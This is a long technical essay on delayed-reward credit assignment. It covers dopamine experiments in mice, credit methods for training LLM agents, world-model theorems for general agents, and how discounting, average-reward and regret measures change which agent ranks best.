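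Later experiments from the same laboratory varied the time between rewards. Mice that waited about ten minutes between rewards needed roughly a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward as mice that waited one minute, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. The backward model predicts this because it learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would need a similar number of pairings in both groups. One could make its learning rate depend on the interval, but standard TD theory gives no reason to expect that exact trade-off between the interval and the number of pairings.

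Supporters of TD learning replied with a different experiment. Qian, Uchida, Gershman and colleagues trained mice to expect a reward after an odour, then added rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour announced the extra rewards, neither response changed. This is hard to explain by looking back from rewards, since the original odour comes before the same share of rewards in both cases. A TD model can explain the difference because unannounced rewards raise the value of the time between trials, so the original odour adds less to what the mouse already expects. When a second odour announces the extra rewards, that odour predicts them instead.

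The TD model worked only with a suitable representation of the time between trials, which the researchers first designed by hand. They then found that recurrent networks trained by TD learning developed a similar one, so it is reasonable for the model to assume it. Neither side's model easily explains all of these results, and an animal might well learn in both directions. The experiments also don't show that mice infer causes in the strict sense, because the mice didn't produce the odours or the sugar, and comparing how often two things occur together can't distinguish a cause from a reliable sign.

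### Giving every turn of a long run the same credit

Most methods for training language models don't try to work out which actions within a run earned the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt then gets that attempt's score.

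This is Monte Carlo credit with a group average as the baseline, so it has the same trouble with long runs. Zhang's survey first appeared in April 2026 and now covers work up to the end of July. It reports that a single answer to a reasoning problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while an agent's run routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000. The survey counts 56 methods for dividing credit more finely, nearly all of them for single agents.

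Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, credit each tool call with how much easier it made the right answer to predict. They train agents on research questions with known answers. After each call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far and assigns a probability to the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

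$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the remaining gap earns log 2, about 0.69, wherever it comes in the run. The total credit depends only on the first and last transcripts, so an agent can't collect more by adding useless searches. The method is close to RUDDER's, except that the model predicts the answer rather than the reward. TRACE also passes some credit back to each call from the next two, because a search may only find a link that the agent opens later. It keeps the GRPO score too.

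*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own summaries to identify important turns. When its transcript grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied key evidence. The method then compares these citations across attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts cite similar turns and no failed attempt does, those turns get extra credit. If only failed attempts cite them, they get a larger penalty. If both successful and failed attempts cite them, they get no extra credit.

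Both methods improved results on BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer hard questions. The scores below are percentages, and "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Method and model size | Before training | GRPO | Best other baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 4B | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 35.6 |
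| TRACE, 30B | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
| Self-Credit, 8B | 3.6 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit, 32B | 10.8 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

The two sets of scores aren't comparable because Tao and colleagues trained on synthetic questions, whereas Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus itself and tested on the other 83. The 32B model's lead over the best baseline is only about five questions, though averaging over three training runs makes it more reliable. In TRACE's ablations, which are single runs, turning off the credit for individual calls brought the 4B model back to 30.0, the same as GRPO, which suggests that the gain comes from the finer credit.

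TRACE measures a real effect of a tool call, since the call brought the new text into the transcript. But it doesn't compare the result with what a different call would have found, so a careless search that happens to turn up the answer gets as much credit as a good one. It also measures what helps the frozen model predict the answer, which may differ from what helps the agent find it.

Self-Credit depends more plainly on correlation. Suppose that agents always look up a person's birthplace after finding the right person, although the question doesn't require it. The lookup appears only in successful attempts, so it gets extra credit. If every attempt begins with the same essential search, that search appears in both successes and failures, so it gets no extra credit. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently, which is rarely true of a search that is useful only if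 the agent later opens the right page.

Another way to work out which earlier events earned a reward is to ask a language model. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) calls this an explanatory world model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the record of a run, names the earlier events that plausibly led to each later one, and gives each earlier event a weight. An algorithm then moves the reward to those events, and can repeat the process from each of them. In one example from Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the agent received 4 points at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of explanations moved the points to those three achievements, and the second moved some of the points further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe.

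They compared this with LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model to divide up rewards. The two methods scored similarly in Crafter runs of 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps the new method scored about twice as high. On the harder level of WordCraft, a game about combining items into new ones, the new method nearly matched a version that had the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned.

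These explanations come from a language model's prior knowledge, such as that pickaxes are for mining stone, rather than from correlations in the agent's own runs. The model can therefore credit an action that the agent always takes, and may give no credit to a whistle that merely accompanies success, which is an advantage over the other methods. But nobody changes an action to check the explanation, and both games mostly follow common sense. In a game where keys jam doors and whistling opens them, the same knowledge would lead the model to credit the wrong action.

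*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) also builds on the hindsight coefficient. It aims to estimate how much more likely an action is in runs that succeed, which is HCA's ratio with success as the outcome. Since that is hard to measure directly, the method compares the probability the model gives an action after seeing helpful advice with the probability it gives without the advice. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, a 7B model succeeded 89.1% of the time with AgentOPSD, against 81.2% with GRPO. However, an earlier method that used the same advice reached 88.4%, so most of the gain may come from the advice itself. Li fairly describes the approach as "retrospective and evidential", since it measures evidence of success and doesn't test what caused it.

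A signal can help assign credit even if it isn't designed to measure cause. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the single step, and gives the single step more weight when the model's response was unusual for it. With this method, a 1.5B model reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.5%. An unusual response probably marks a point where the model could easily have done something else, and such points are more likely to matter.

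The most direct way to measure what an action caused is to rerun the task from a saved point with a different action, which none of these methods does. Researchers can often do this for an agent that works in software, but it takes many extra turns. Trying one alternative at each turn of a 64-turn run, and continuing each to the usual end, would add about 2,000 turns. With only one alternative per turn, luck would still affect the comparison.

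## Whether long-range competence requires a world model

A TD learner that can see whether it has the key needs no world model to do well in the corridor. With enough practice, and with later rewards counted in full, it would do as well in a corridor a thousand steps long. So a long delay doesn't by itself make a world model necessary. It is harder to say whether an agent could pursue many different distant goals without one.

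### Brooks and the good regulator

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the door does not need to store a description of it, and intelligent behaviour can come from a continuous loop of perceiving and acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept that model-free agents have since succeeded at a wide range of tasks, but point out that such agents may have learned models nobody built into them. Brooks was objecting to representations engineers designed by hand. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) note in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that his argument leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit models.

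Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in 1970. Their good regulator theorem holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, where a regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues argue that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model, but the rule can assign the same action to every state, so even an agent that always walks forward would count as having a model of its surroundings.

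Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that applies more widely. Whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. The model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain systems that do well with no apparent model. The result is sound, but it can't show whether an agent has learned anything about its environment.

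### What Richens and colleagues assume

Richens and colleagues start from competence at many goals. Their theorem has three sets of premises.

- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always observes the full state. The agent can also get from any state to any other.
- **The goals.** A sub-goal is to reach one of a chosen set of situations now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth.
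- **The agent.** It receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy determines an approximate value for every transition probability in the environment. They call any such approximation a world model. It covers transitions but not rewards, which the goals replace.

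The agent can't go back in the original corridor, which breaks one premise. Suppose instead that it returns to step 0 after the door and hands in the key. Suppose also that the key is slippery, so reaching for it succeeds with probability *P* = 0.7. A researcher who doesn't know *P* can then work it out from the agent's choices.

### Reading a probability from either-or choices

The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent must first step left or right, then reach for the key 25 times. If it stepped left, it must get the key at most *k* times, and if it stepped right, more than *k* times. The agent can't make the key less slippery, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative.

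With *P* = 0.7, the chance of at most 17 successes is 49%, and the chance of at most 18 is 66%. A perfect agent therefore steps right when *k* is 17 and left when *k* is 18. The researcher tests each *k* in turn, sees the choice switch at 18, and estimates *P* as (18 − 0.5)/25 = 0.70. The researcher needs to observe only the agent's first action for each goal. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the full transition function.

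An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place, but not too far away. When it steps left, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times what it would have been had it stepped right, so the probability of a result at least as extreme as the switching point is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability of a result *t* or more standard deviations from the average, in one direction, is at most 1/(1 + *t*²). Together, these bounds give *t* ≤ 1/√(1 − δ) for the switching point.

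With *N* attempts, the proportion of successes has a standard deviation of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Writing $\hat P$ for the estimate, the error is therefore at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound is largest at *P* = 0.5. For a perfect agent with goals of depth 51, the error is then at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, has the same error bound at depth 501, because √(0.5/(500 × 0.1)) is also 0.1. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the recovered model as accurate as one likes.

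The bound is zero when a transition is certain or impossible, because an agent with δ below 1 never chooses an alternative that can't succeed. But for a rare event, such as a guard taking the key once in a hundred laps, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02. That is twice the event's probability, so a perfect agent at that depth needn't know that the guard exists.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence, regardless of how long they take. "Take the key, then eventually reach the door with it" has a depth of 2 whether the corridor has ten steps or ten thousand. The theorem does not discount late success or penalise slowness, so an agent that takes a million steps to achieve a goal counts as fully successful. The theorem applies to agents that can handle long sequences of sub-goals and has no direct bearing on how long an agent waits for a reward.

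### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
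|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average.

However, each of these agents already had a world model, since it estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, and its remaining error at great depth is about what one would expect from inaccuracies in the agents' own models. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from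 an agent's choices, but no evidence that a capable agent must have one, because the researchers built one into every agent they tested.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", but its policy cannot be used to narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

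The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A researcher who sees only the policy can't rule out that the agent is in such an environment.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can reach for the key with either hand, and the left hand works 70% of the time and the right hand 60%. A perfect one-step agent uses its left hand, which shows only that the left hand is at least as good as the right. The probabilities could just as well be 20% and 10%. The choices of an agent with deeper goals reveal more about the probabilities because it has to compare different numbers of successes over many attempts.

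This also explains why the theorem requires that the agent can return. In the original one-way corridor, the agent gets a single attempt at the key, and an either-or goal with one attempt reveals only whether *P* is above or below one half.

### Randomness and average performance

A deterministic agent commits to one alternative, but many learned policies choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these policies, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

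The guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent with *P* = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18. Cifuentes finds this natural, since a random policy can mix the options instead of working out exactly which is better.

The experiment showed that requiring the agent to do reasonably well at every goal is less realistic. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead limits the agent's average failure, and also allows random policies. He treats each choice as a bet. If one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent whose success rate is at least 90% of the best possible can choose the worse side at most 15% of the time. An agent's choices on nearly even bets reveal little, because choosing the worse side hardly lowers its success rate.

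Averaging weakens the guarantee, because an agent with a low average failure rate can still fail at every goal that concerns one transition. In the original bound, deeper goals reduce the error for any δ below 1. Nayebi's bound includes an error from average failure that stays the same at any depth, so with an average failure rate of 5%, the bound can't fall below 0.05.

### When the agent can't see the state

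Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden states. Cifuentes proves that his bound still holds when the agent sees only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. He explains that this result, which seems too strong, arises because the goals refer to the true states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. A blind agent can wander at random until it has reached for the key 25 times, and can succeed without ever knowing it. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing how slippery the key is.

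Cifuentes points out that the result may fail if the agent is penalized for being slow, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. This is a serious limitation for delayed rewards, because discounting penalizes delay. The result also fails if the goals refer to observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at every goal about what it will see without knowing anything about how one state leads to another.

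Nayebi reaches a more cautious conclusion because his goals for hidden-state problems do refer to observations. Different hidden environments can then produce the same behaviour, so a researcher cannot in general recover the true transition probabilities, but can recover the agent's predictions of what it will observe after a given sequence of actions.

Simple yes-or-no bets are not enough to measure an agent's probability estimate. An agent that bets on the door opening shows that it considers this more likely than not, but it would make the same bet at 60% or 90%. Nayebi instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the door to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the door, its estimate is about 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 5 percentage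 points.

The bets also have to be informative. If the door opens on almost every run, an agent that always bets on it does very well without distinguishing one situation from another. The good regulator theorem has the same gap. Nayebi also proves that when the right bets differ between situations, the agent's memory must differ too, much as Yamin and colleagues did for the sign in the corridor.

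Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states another way. They assume that the environment can be reset, so a researcher can recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting histories that lead to roughly the same beliefs, instead of requiring exact matches, greatly reduces the number of attempts and adds only a small error. The method suits software and laboratory tasks better than settings where an agent's mistakes are permanent.

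### How many goals, and how much of the world

The theorem assumes success at every goal up to a certain depth, but its proof uses far fewer goals. For the slippery key, it uses only the 26 goals with *k* from 0 to 25. Each goal is complicated, though, because a condition such as "at most 17 successes" covers millions of sequences of success and failure.

Cifuentes shows that goals with just two sequences are enough to estimate *P*, the chance of getting the key on each try. For example, an agent might choose between getting the key *r* times in a row and missing it once. If *P* is 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 34%, the chance of four is 24%, and the chance of a single miss is 30%. A perfect agent therefore chooses the successes when *r* is 3 and the miss when *r* is 4. From these two choices, we can infer that *P* is between 0.68 and 0.72. As goals get deeper, the error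 shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the original bound guarantees.

These results make the theorem harder to dismiss, because the goals it needs are few and ordinary. But the agent still has to succeed at them for every transition the model should cover. If it can handle only goals about the key, we can learn from its choices how slippery the key is, but nothing about the guard. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a result that fits this narrower competence: agents that can carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models led to higher rewards than planning with full ones, so a full model may not be desirable.

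Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must learn an approximate causal model if it can adapt to a large set of changes in its environment. Such a model can contain more information than transition probabilities do. In a corridor where the key rattles in the bag, an agent can learn from the transition probabilities that the key and the rattle occur together, but it may not learn which causes the other. It can pursue any goal in that corridor without knowing. But if someone puts a loose coin in the bag, an agent that takes every rattle as a sign of the key will expect the door to open when it won't.

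### What one reward function requires

Most reinforcement learning agents pursue a single reward function. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much can be learned about the environment from an optimal policy for one reward function, assuming that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely before the policy is known.

With *n* states (here *n* no longer means depth) and *m* actions, there are $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is the single best policy in an equal share of the possible environments. The reason is symmetry. If one policy is best in some environment, swapping the effects of the relevant actions produces another environment in which a different policy is best. Knowing the best policy therefore leaves $1/m^n$ of the possibilities, and the information gained is

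$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m \ \text{bits}.$$

For 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that records the best action in each state takes about 46 bits. A full model of that environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. Recording only whether each probability is high or low, at one bit each, would take 1,900 bits. Knowing the best action in each state doesn't determine any single one of these probabilities.

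The amount of information an agent's policy contains about its environment is the same for every discount factor (γ) between 0 and 1 and for every reward function that distinguishes at least two states. An agent with γ = 0.999 takes into account rewards much further in the future than one with γ = 0.1, but its policy contains exactly as much information about the environment. This is the clearest evidence that competence over long delays doesn't by itself require a fuller model. The requirement increases with the number of different goals.

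The result covers only perfect, deterministic policies without memory, in fully observed environments where reward depends on the state. It also describes environments drawn at random, in which almost every action matters. But in the corridor, nothing the agent does after step 0 affects its reward, so the best policy shows only that taking the key is better than leaving it.

### Containing a model and planning with one

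Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents, and the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, the conference version of their paper, includes the phrase "no capability without understanding". Among the limitations, however, they state that the theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows.

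A simple example shows how large this gap is. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, a designer could store the right first action for each of the 26 values of *k*, for a total of 52,000 entries. Another 380 entries could list which action to take in each state to reach each of the 19 others. The resulting agent would succeed at all the 25-attempt goals used in the proof, and a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, even though it would only look up stored answers and never predict what follows from an action.

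The table does contain the information. Reducing each row of 26 answers to its switching point would turn the table into a list of approximate transition probabilities. In this sense the agent must have the knowledge, as the theorem says, but the knowledge may be in a form that is useless for anything else. If someone made the key less slippery, a planner would have to change only one probability, but an agent using the table would have to correct many entries. Experimenters test for planning by making such changes, but the theorem assumes that the environment never changes, so it doesn't distinguish between these agents.

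In practice, general agents probably have to compute their answers, because there are too many possible goals to store an answer for each. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs that a sub-goal can include or leave out, which gives about 10³⁰ possible sub-goals, and the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. An agent that succeeds at nearly all of them must use some compact method, and predicting consequences with a model is the most obvious candidate. This argument is persuasive, but it assumes limited memory, which the theorem does not. It also doesn't require a hand-designed model, since the Sokoban agent learned internal plans that guided its moves without being given one.

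For the same reason, the theorem is a weaker argument against model-free training than Richens and colleagues suggest. They think the theorem removes a key motivation for model-free training, because the agent has to learn a model anyway. But an engineer may still find it easier to let a model emerge from practice at many tasks than to build and train one separately. The theorem limits what a general agent can do without knowledge of its environment, but leaves open how the agent should acquire that knowledge. Brooks's position remains tenable for a robot with a few fixed tasks, and perhaps for a more general one whose knowledge is spread through its habits.

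Recovering a model from choices can also miss knowledge that an agent has. A planner that ignores everything beyond the next five steps leaves the key behind, even with a perfect model of the corridor. Judged by that choice alone, it seems not to know that the key opens the door. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and note that examining a network's internal activity may succeed in such cases. Their own method has the advantage of needing no access to the network's internals and no prior guess about where the model might be.

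## How the time span of a performance measure changes which agent is better

A performance measure is the rule a judge uses to score an agent, and it can apply whether or not the agent sees its score. A planner that looks only five steps ahead leaves the key behind. If the performance measure also counts only those five steps, the planner scores higher than an agent that takes the key.

### Three ways to add up the same rewards

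Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, describe three standard measures. A finite-horizon total adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after them. The discounted return has no such cut-off, but distant rewards count for less. The long-run average reward is the average per step as the number of steps $h$ grows without limit:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r_t\right].$$

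The table compares an agent that always takes the key with one that never does. It leaves out the random rewards, which are the same on average for both.

| Measure | Lead of the agent that takes the key |
|---|---|
| Total over any horizon that ends before the door | −1 |
| Total over all eleven steps | +9 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | +2.49 |
| Discounted return, γ ≈ 0.794 | 0 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.5 | −0.99 |
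| Average reward, one run followed by endless steps with no reward | 0 |
| Average reward, corridor repeated for ever | +0.82 per step |

The key-taker's discounted lead is −1 + 10γ¹⁰, which is zero when γ is about 0.794. The two agents tie on average reward after a single run because a one-off gain of 9 averages to zero over endless steps. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by comparing the extra reward each agent earned early on. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) instead treats the end of each run as a return to the start, which restores the key-taker's lead.

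In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the best of three paths depends on the performance measure. The first path gives a reward of 2 per step after a two-step wait, the second gives 10 per step after five steps, and the third gives 11 per step after six. Over the first five steps, only the first path earns any reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second path is best. The third path has the highest long-run average reward, and it also has the highest discounted return when γ is above about 0.909.

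Sometimes the discount factor describes a real feature of the task. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of an interest rate and a constant risk that the task ends. If the corridor has a 10% chance of closing for good after each step, the agent reaches the door 35% of the time. The key-taker then leads by 2.49 in expected undiscounted reward, the same lead as discounting with γ = 0.9 gives.

Discounting can change the ranking of agents in ways the judge may not want. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that discounting doesn't affect the ranking when every run ends at the same step with a single reward for success, because it multiplies every agent's score by the same factor. If runs can end early, a faster but less reliable agent can score higher. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, an agent that succeeds at step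 10 on half of its runs scores 0.17, while one that succeeds at step 20 on 90% of its runs scores 0.11.

An agent may even have reason to avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and the goal at one end. From the other end, the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying away costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and staying away costs 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the costs are about 13.1 and 20, so reaching the goal is better.

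### Whether discounting is a sound objective

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting in continuing tasks, such as managing a warehouse's stock, which don't divide into separate runs. Their objection concerns agents that face too many states to list, and so choose actions with a compact formula, such as a neural network. This is called function approximation, and an agent that uses it can't represent every possible policy.

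By the usual definition, the best policy has the highest discounted return from every state. An agent that can store a separate action for each state can always represent such a policy, but an agent that uses function approximation may not be able to.

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and has to behave the same way in both. Action A earns 3 in the first room and nothing in the second, while action B earns nothing in the first and 2 in the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always choosing A is worth 4 starting from the first room and 2 starting from the second, while always choosing B is worth about 1.33 and 2.67. Neither policy is better from both rooms, so the usual definition of a better policy doesn't rank them.

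The judge could weight each room by how often the agent is there. Each room then counts for half, and the policies score 3 and 2. But Naik and colleagues point out that this weighting makes the discount factor irrelevant to the ranking, because

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V_\pi(s)=\frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$ under policy π, and $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward per step. The averages here are 1.5 and 1. Naik and colleagues conclude that the judge might as well use average reward from the start.

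The judge could also count only the discounted return from the starting state. This measure ranks all policies, and maximizing it is a proper optimization problem, despite the title of Naik and colleagues' paper. They object that an agent that runs for years may never return to its starting state, so its first few steps shouldn't decide its score. The objection is persuasive for a warehouse, but much less so for the corridor, where every run starts at step 0.

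One reply is to use a higher discount factor. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which any policy with the best discounted returns also has the best average reward. This threshold is about 0.909 in the example with three paths. Naik and colleagues accept that such a threshold exists, but point out that it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer usually doesn't know. Many learning algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1.

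Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) provide evidence of this difficulty in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They trained four algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks and judged them by average reward. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. In a swimming task, however, the higher value improved two of the algorithms roughly eightfold relative to random behaviour. Average reward gives distant rewards full weight, but agents trained to give those rewards more weight usually did worse within the 3 million steps allowed.

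Part of the trouble is that a high γ adds a large constant to every value. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the example of a three-state loop that pays 3 once per lap, for an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the three values are all between 98.99 and 101.01, and a small error can hide the differences between them. They therefore subtract a running estimate of the average reward, $\bar R$, in the TD error:

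$$\delta_t=r_t-\bar R+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The values in the example then run from −1.01 to 1.01. This correction made high discount factors much easier to use on small problems. On the larger robot tasks, Wan and colleagues found that performance still fell as γ approached 1, but much less sharply.

Discounting also has practical advantages. Dewanto and Gallagher note that it makes estimates less noisy and that its theory needs fewer assumptions about which states an agent can return to. A designer can keep these advantages by using γ only in the learning algorithm and judging the agent some other way. According to *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021), practitioners often use a different discount factor for learning than for evaluation. Naik and colleagues' objection therefore applies much more strongly to scoring agents with discounting than to training them with it.

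The judge's choice of where a run ends can matter as much as γ. In one of Wan and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid robot earns reward for moving forward, and each fall subtracts 10 from its reward and returns it to the start. They trained one group of agents to count rewards after a fall and another to ignore them. With the algorithm that did best on these tasks, the agents that counted later rewards averaged 8.0 per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while the others averaged 6.2 and fell 1.4 times. By average reward, the agents that counted later rewards are better. If the judge instead counts only the reward earned before a fall, they score roughly 500 and the others about 44,000.

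### Scoring an agent while it learns

A learner also gains and loses reward before it settles on a policy. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a guarantee of eventually finding the best policy is useless in practice if learning is too slow. Counting the steps until an agent gets close to the best result is more informative, but doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses along the way. Regret includes those losses because it is the reward an agent would have earned by behaving optimally from the start, minus what it actually earned.

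Suppose one learner skips the key for its first 50 runs and then always takes it. Each missed key reduces its reward by 9, so its regret reaches 450 and then stops growing. A second learner takes the key on 95% of its runs from the start and never improves, so its regret grows by an average of 0.45 per run. After 200 runs, the second learner's regret averages 90, compared with 450 for the first. The first learner has lower regret only after 1,000 runs, although its policy is better from run 51 onwards.

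In a continuing task, the comparison is with the best long-run average reward, $g^*$, so regret after $T$ steps is

$$Tg^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

Luck also affects this figure. Over 100 runs of the corridor, the random rewards alone have a standard deviation of 15, which is more than the agent loses by missing a key. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) removes this noise by adding up the expected loss from each action instead of using the rewards the agent received.

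Longer runs make low regret harder to guarantee. According to Murphy, for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run, the best achievable worst-case regret after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{HSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner therefore needs a number of steps proportional to $HSA$ to bring regret per step down to a given level. Doubling the corridor's length doubles $H$ and nearly doubles the number of states, so the guarantee requires almost four times as many steps. The corridor is far easier than the worst case, because only one decision matters.

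Some researchers think regret against a fixed best policy is also the wrong standard for an agent that never stops learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that optimal policies, expected sums of reward and tests divided into episodes all suit such agents poorly, and that these conventions reinforce one another.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

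Researchers use similar names for three quantities that affect how hard it is to learn from late rewards. One is the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead a discounted learner looks. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher report many results in which a learner needs more experience as this number grows, because information about each reward has to reach more states. When rewards are rare, a γ below the Blackwell threshold can improve results by making the learner's value estimates more accurate.

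The effective horizon measures how much an agent has to search before random play can show it the right action. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define it with a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, finishes each one with $m$ random continuations and compares the average returns. With $A$ actions available, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

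$$H=k+\log_A m$$

that finds the best policy at least half the time. The algorithm needs $T^2A^H$ steps of experience, where $T$ is now the length of a run, so each extra unit of $H$ multiplies the cost by $A$.

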